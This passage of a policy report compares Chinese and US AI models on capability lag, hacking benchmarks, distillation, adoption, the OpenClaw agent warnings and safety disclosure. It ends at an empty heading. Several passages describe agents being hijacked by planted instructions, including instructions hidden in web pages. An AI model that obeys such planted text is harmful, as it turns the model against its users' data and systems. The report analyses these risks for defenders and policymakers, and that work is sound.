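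Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which was already popular with developers under the name Ox Alpha.

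### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that an average of raw percentages would mean little, so CAISI borrows a technique from school testing called item response theory. From a table of right and wrong answers, the technique estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version the students are AI models. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

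p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), therefore equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI converts ability to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten.

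For example, if one model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points ahead has odds of 3 to 1 and solves the task 75% of the time. The same lead would turn a 10% chance into 25%, and a 90% chance into 96%.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting one trend line through the best US models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 800 points, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

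The gap came almost entirely from a few kinds of task. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test. But on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. It also scored 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 32% against 71% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and V4 Pro did worse on them. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish, so two months probably understates how far V4 Pro trails the US models.

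### Weak points in CAISI's estimates

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved fewer than half as many of the hacking puzzles. This doesn't fit well with the assumption behind a single score, that a more able model has the same advantage on every task. CAISI weights five fields equally, and a different weighting would produce a different estimate of the lag. The mathematics results also add little information now that all the leading models score above 90%.

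This is a general problem with using the same tests for years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* handles it by dividing AI's recent history into eras and scoring each model relative to the best result of its era. By that measure, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But these scores can't be converted into a lag in months as directly as CAISI's can.

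Outsiders can't check all of CAISI's results either. PortBench is private, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them. But keeping a test private also stops developers from training on it, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Training on leaked or similar questions could explain the difference, or private tests might cover skills that open models lack.

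CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and a fixed limit on how much text it could process. This is fair in one sense, but it doesn't account for V4 Pro's low running cost. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. With equal spending, V4 Pro could work for longer or try more often, which might narrow the gap.

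Small differences in scores can also change the estimated lag by months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had nearly identical scores on most of the tests given to both, such as 42% and 44% on PortBench and 91% and 90% on graduate-level science questions. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles, with 39% to V4 Pro's estimated 32%. But the July assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and that alone could have shortened the measured lag.

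Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI judged it probably the best open model for coding but found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for that purpose, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

These problems suggest that CAISI's figures could easily be off by a couple of months, but not that Chinese models have caught up.

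### Kimi K3 and the gap in hacking

Hacking ability matters more to the safety argument than an overall average does. In July 2026, before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score reflects how many milestones the model reaches, starting with crashing V8. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

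Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack ability, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 could often make some progress towards an attack, but it did not achieve code execution, the most serious kind, on any of the 41 flaws. The best models achieved it on an average of 20.

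The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the most reliable of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

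K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most those models could do. The comparison therefore measures ability, not how much help an ordinary user could get from each model.

The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contained a planted route for the attacker. K3's one success means that it can attack a small, poorly defended network when directed to and given a way in, but this is little evidence of whether it could attack a well-defended company.

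AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also compared open and closed models, on a larger set of hacking tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. The lag grew with the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

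V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan.

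GLM-5.3 then improved sharply on GLM-5.2. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it completed attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies in April, so the lag on this one test was about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combined several hacking tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

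A November test by the evaluation company Vals also found a fairly small gap. An unspecified open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated network break-ins, compared with 81% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required getting through one company's network to reach another's. DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

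The DeepSeek model cost $2–3 per attempt, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's. AISI found an even larger difference on its simulated network, where a run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs would help with tasks the weaker model sometimes solves, but not with a step it can never get past.

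The best US models have improved since July. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted attack route in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This network also lacked human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the July comparison with K3 no longer shows how far Chinese models trail the best US ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a poor measure of that gap, because Moonshot removed hacking material from its training.

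### Why the estimates differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. Raschka takes an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and K3 was 95 days behind.

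Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 on the group's general capability index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, but Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

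| Source | What it measured | Models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
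| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General capability | V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Part of the spread arises because V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro are different models from different months. The lag usually shrinks when a new Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed.

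Raschka's method tends to give shorter lags than a trend line like CAISI's, because it compares each open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high. Suppose the best closed score jumps from 300 to 340 on 1 September. Open models that score 301 and 340 would both be matched to the September model, but CAISI's trend line would match the 301-point model to a much earlier date.

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This has mattered little so far because the best open models have been Chinese, but it will matter more if other Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed. The studies also cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, and Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

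Benchmarks may overstate how capable Chinese models are in general. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because it seemed to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6–18 months behind the best closed ones throughout their history. Both estimates are informed judgements rather than measurements.

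A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. If US models improve faster than before, a steady four-month lag means that difference is growing. K3.1 Pro was three months behind on Raschka's measure in early December. But in November it had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which uses a newer mix of tests, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, Tom's Hardware reported.

The choice of estimate depends on the purpose. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For that purpose, the range of four to seven months is the most relevant, and planning for four is probably safer.

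### The limits set by chips

Chinese founders describe a much larger gap in computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States, which put it two years behind. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said in January that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while the comparable Chinese companies invested less than $40 billion.

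Liang's estimate of a two-year gap is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months because Liang was describing the resources for building models and CAISI the models themselves. A follower needs fewer resources than a leader because it can read published research, see which products succeed and skip some of the failed experiments. Founders who are short of chips also have good reason to emphasise the shortage to investors and officials, though the spending figures suggest Liang was not exaggerating by much.

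Domestic chips have not closed the gap. Liang said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Huawei had limited production capacity. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving its software to Huawei's chips. Other companies had rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US government has tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Z.ai had allegedly delayed releases as a result, and that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

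Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's electricity, engineers and data, which people often cite as reasons it will catch up, cannot make up for missing chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use without chips to run. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet.

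Qian's argument about electricity is the most persuasive of the three because it rests on a physical limit. The argument about researchers is weaker because a few excellent people can make a big difference to a small laboratory. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and still produced models that were only months behind.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. For example, it might send a US model a million programming questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. Many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling US models without permission.

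On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced US models in targeted and malicious campaigns, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. In October Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences. US companies also hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful to an imitator.

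Outsiders can't tell just by looking at a model whether its developer deliberately copied a US one. A model may write like Claude because its developer collected Claude's answers on purpose, or because text by Claude and ChatGPT is all over the internet and ends up in ordinary training data. Only the US companies' records of suspicious accounts, or the Chinese companies' training records, could show how much deliberate copying took place.

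Even some people inclined to believe the accusation don't think distillation explains everything. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude for Kimi K3, but attributes many of K3's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that distillation alone could not explain K3's performance (Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*). His view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people saw its Chinese rivals as mere copyists. Moonshot also had limited time to distill Anthropic's best model. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 became publicly available only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

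Distillation matters to safety because it may transfer skills more easily than safeguards. A model trained to imitate Claude's answers about code can get better at programming, but it doesn't acquire the filters that Anthropic runs outside Claude to block dangerous conversations. The Chinese developer would have to build its own filters.

How long the lag lasts also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, better defences at US companies should leave them further behind, but if they mostly rely on their own research, the defences will make little difference and chips will matter more. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show which is the case, because Moonshot released it in the same month that Anthropic described its new defences and must have done most of the training earlier.

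## How widely Chinese models and agents are used

The best Chinese models trail the best US models by some months, but Chinese open-weight models are the most widely used. Most of the prominent open language models that programmers download and adapt are Chinese. Since the spring of 2026, Chinese models have also processed more text than US models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models.

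Wide use multiplies the effect of any flaw. If an agent obeys an outsider's planted instructions in one task out of 10,000, it would be hijacked 100 times a day at a million daily tasks and 10,000 times a day at a hundred million. If thousands of products run on the same model, an attack that works on one may also work on the others.

### Downloads

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts a download whenever a computer requests certain model files (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count, while an automated software test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year. Downloads are therefore better evidence of which models developers are working with than of how many people use the resulting products.

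*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Other estimates are lower because they cover different models or periods. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the previous year, but it counted every kind of model on the site, including many from individuals with no clear nationality. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, the Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues found a Chinese share of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American 15.8%. Most of China's growth came after August 2025.

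*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced in August 2026 over 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. The article compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and six months at that rate would come to less than a billion. Their count leaves out specialised models and other download sites, which may explain part of the difference. Even by their count, Qwen's February downloads were more than double the combined total of the next eight major developers.

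### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by adapting an existing one, for example by training it further on medical notes. It starts from the original's weights, so it can inherit the original's weaknesses as well as its skills.

Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives of major language models in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of the 70% were based on Qwen. The Trivium China Podcast says that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now have a Chinese base, which is probably true of new derivatives but not of all those on the site.

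Chinese models are very unlikely to account for 70% of the total stock of derivatives on Hugging Face. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 derivatives, Google's models have 82,506, and Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen therefore has only about 52% of the derivatives of these three companies' models. For the Chinese share of the whole site to reach 70%, the other Chinese families would together need more derivatives than Qwen.

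The number of Qwen derivatives also depends on how they are defined. Alibaba says there are more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 under a strict definition and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Many derivatives also have few users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

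### OpenRouter traffic and the share of global use

Token counts from the platform OpenRouter measure use more directly than downloads do. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The top nine models included six Chinese ones, which accounted for 111 trillion tokens (53% of the total), and three American ones, which accounted for 19 trillion. That ratio of nearly six to one exaggerates the Chinese lead, because 38% of the tokens went to models outside the top nine.

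Chinese models went from a minority to a majority of traffic on OpenRouter in less than a year. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), Chinese open models averaged 13% of tokens in the year to November 2025 and came close to 30% in some weeks. The 30% was a weekly peak on this one platform, but people have since quoted it as China's share of global AI use. Chinese models' share has stayed above 30% every week since 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. They led on almost every day from about 19 March and reached nearly two-thirds of traffic in July, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

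Much of this growth is due to price. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open models cost 60–90% less, and the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars. JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so they explain little of the growth. The growth also comes from users outside China. By mid-July, Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026).

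However, OpenRouter's figures leave out consumer apps, models that companies run on their own machines, and anything customers buy directly from a model developer or a large cloud provider. OpenAI never ranked first among model developers in JDN's twelve months of data, probably because most of its customers go to it directly. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch models, so it is likely to attract software developers who shop around on price. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one agent running overnight can use more tokens than many people chatting.

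No reliable figure exists for the Chinese share of AI use worldwide. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) comes closer to counting people by adjusting anonymous data from Microsoft's products for each country's devices, internet access and population. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, but found little use in North America and Europe, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). DeepSeek often did well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The figure for China is hard to believe because ByteDance's Doubao is so popular there. Microsoft's data may miss much of what people do on Chinese phones.

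### Use inside China and the AI Plus plan

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 602 million a year later. The later figure is more than 40% of the population, but it includes people who use a chatbot only occasionally.

The government wants AI to be used much more widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets a target of over 70% adoption for agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. It doesn't define what the percentages are a share of, so officials will have some freedom to decide when they have met the targets. The plan also calls for precautions against false output, opaque models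 and algorithmic discrimination, but it sets no numerical targets for safety, so local officials may well put adoption first.

Agents are already in use on phones and in offices. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced about 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek, which help officials with tasks such as drafting and checking documents. In December ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with a Doubao assistant that could read the screen and operate other companies' apps. Some users were then logged out of WeChat. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in banking and payment apps.

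CAICT, a state think tank that tests AI systems, published its first 2026 results on agents that run on users' devices. According to *AI Safety in China*, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Such an agent might refuse to write a threat but still forward someone's private messages to a stranger. CAICT doesn't name the products it tests, so buyers can't use the results to choose a safer agent.

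### The OpenClaw episode

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and sends it requests through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw passes each request to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, such as opening a file or sending an email, and sends the model the result. It repeats this until the task is finished. Plugins, which strangers can write, give it more abilities.

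OpenClaw became a craze in China in early 2026. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people called using it "raising a lobster", after its red lobster logo, and that some queued to have it installed on their laptops. It appealed to ordinary users because it could do chores on their computers instead of only answering questions. The major Chinese cloud companies made it easier to try by offering one-click installation, according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). They had a commercial reason to do so, since agents use a lot of computing power. The Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on OpenClaw.

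The first official warning came before the craze peaked. On 5 February the industry ministry said that default or badly chosen settings could expose OpenClaw users to cyberattacks and data leaks, according to Devdiscourse's *Security Alert* (2026). Five more warnings or sets of guidelines followed in March:

- On 10 March CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity, called the default settings "extremely fragile". An attacker who got in could easily take full control of the system, and careless installation had already caused serious security problems, as Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report. CNCERT also warned of malicious plugins, misunderstood requests and hijacking through instructions hidden in web pages.
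- On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, IT departments, personal assistants and financial trading. It told users to install official updates, limit OpenClaw's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needed, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).
- On 13 March a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly reachable from the public internet, as Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, reports.
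- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". It warned of stolen data, hijacked devices and excessive permissions, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), and of agents spreading misinformation.
- On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association published separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, according to China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

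Most of this was advice. The government didn't ban the public from using OpenClaw, but restrictions applied to state organisations. Bloomberg reported in March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

The harm is hard to measure. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) lists data leaks, attackers taking control of systems, and fraud, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports. A second entry, *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), describes unexpectedly high bills. An agent that runs continuously keeps sending paid requests to its model, which explains the bills.

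The warnings reached many people. The lobster manual topic passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, then drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, and in April it named agent safety among its priorities for the year. An industry alliance began testing the security of cloud providers' OpenClaw services. Researchers at CAICT and two universities found a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a fix. In May, the government issued a policy on agents in general.

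Some of this work would have happened anyway, since China was already drafting agent standards and 13 companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February. Even so, the episode supports the defenders' claim that the Chinese state can respond to a new danger within weeks. It also supports the critics, because cloud companies and a local government were promoting the software while national agencies were still explaining how to use it safely.

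Most of the problems with OpenClaw had little to do with Chinese models. Exposed installations, excessive permissions and malicious plugins would be dangerous whichever model it used. The choice of model does affect the risk of hijacking, because some models follow planted instructions more readily than others.

### DeepSeek's open database and the bans on its app

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz reported it, according to Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak. He told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to find it.

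The leak happened just as R1 was making DeepSeek famous, and the company may have been growing faster than its security team could handle. Requiring a password would have prevented it. The leak is not evidence that R1 behaved unsafely, and training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

Governments restricted the DeepSeek app mainly because of what happens to users' data, which DeepSeek stores in China:

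- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, after the company said that European law didn't apply to it.
- Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early February, citing national security.
- South Korea stopped new downloads in mid-February. Its regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts to a company linked to ByteDance. The app returned in late April after DeepSeek made changes.
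- Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June over unlawful transfers of data to China.

Microsoft also banned its employees from using DeepSeek. Distrust of China influenced some of these decisions, but Italy had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection.

The concerns about data apply much less to the open weights, because a company can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending prompts to DeepSeek. Many American start-ups use Chinese models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. An app ban therefore doesn't stop the models from spreading or fix flaws in the weights.

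### Whether wide use means high risk

The download figures make the spread of dangerous capabilities look greater than it is. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Across all of Hugging Face, the median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters. People use models of that size to search, label and process documents. These models could leak data or make mistakes, but they couldn't give serious help with a biological weapon.

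Older models also account for many downloads. As of May 2026, two of the most downloaded language models of all time were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Newer versions may have better safeguards, but downloaded copies don't update automatically. If Alibaba fixed a weakness in Qwen, the more than 150,000 models derived from it would keep the weakness until their makers rebuilt them or their users switched.

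OpenRouter's traffic goes to newer models and is more concentrated. In the November week Yicai reported on, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 65 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the total. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model Z.ai released in August, ranked third. So the argument that people mostly use small, old models doesn't apply here. A flaw in V4.1-Flash would immediately affect many users.

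Hosted models are easier to protect than models people run themselves, because a hosting company can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. But filters cost money, and hosts of the same open model compete largely on price, so customers can't assume a host has added any. Filters are also less useful against agent hijacking, because a planted instruction can look like ordinary text. Anyone who wants to avoid a host's safeguards can run the weights privately.

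The number of users matters most for everyday failures, such as leaked data, faulty code and hijacked agents, because more users means more people exposed to them. It matters much less for the gravest kinds of deliberate misuse, because a criminal or terrorist group needs only one copy of a sufficiently capable model. The risk of such misuse depends more on the ability and safeguards of the best open model than on how many people have downloaded Qwen.

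Meinhardt and colleagues advise policymakers to base decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese open models. Public data isn't yet detailed enough for that, because it doesn't show how many copies of the most capable models are running, which of them control agents with access to email or payments, or how many have filters around them.

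## What Chinese developers test, withhold and publish

Chinese developers tell the public very little about the safety of their models. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The remaining 13 may have come with safety information that was too vague to count.

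The nine companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The review measured what they disclosed, not what they tested.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that researchers searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models for safety results. They counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive finding about, for example, harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained its model to be safe or had evaluated it.

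DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and red-teaming on them. That may well be true, but DeepSeek doesn't say there which models it tested, what it tested them for or how they did, so SemiAnalysis had good reason to leave such statements out.

The more debatable choice was to count every size and version of a model separately, without extending a flagship's result to its variants. Suppose a company tests its flagship and publishes the results, then releases ten variants, such as smaller copies and a version for programmers. Its rate would be 9%, or one published result for 11 releases. A company that did the same testing but released only the flagship would have a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by their rates, because the companies name and divide up their models differently.

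Variants sometimes need their own tests, because further training can weaken a model's refusals and a version for programmers may be better at hacking than the flagship. Variants also can't explain most of the missing results. If all 857 releases came in families of 11, there would be about 78 families. Even if each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 60% of the families would have no results, and at most nine would have had one at launch.

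The count also goes back to 2021, so it includes many models that were too weak to give serious help with a weapon. The rate for recent flagships could be well above 3.6%. But SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding matters more to the safety argument than the percentage does, and it doesn't depend on the number of variants counted.

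SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers. Google and Meta also release many small models, so the same counting rule might produce low rates for them too. Leading US companies can publish very detailed information about their flagship models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes about a dozen pages of tests in one Anthropic system card. The tests covered virology, whether the model could help someone get dangerous DNA past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, and whether it could greatly speed up state-scale biological research. Anthropic also described its thresholds, the human scores it used for comparison, and its use of model versions without the usual refusals.

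### Grades for Chinese and US companies

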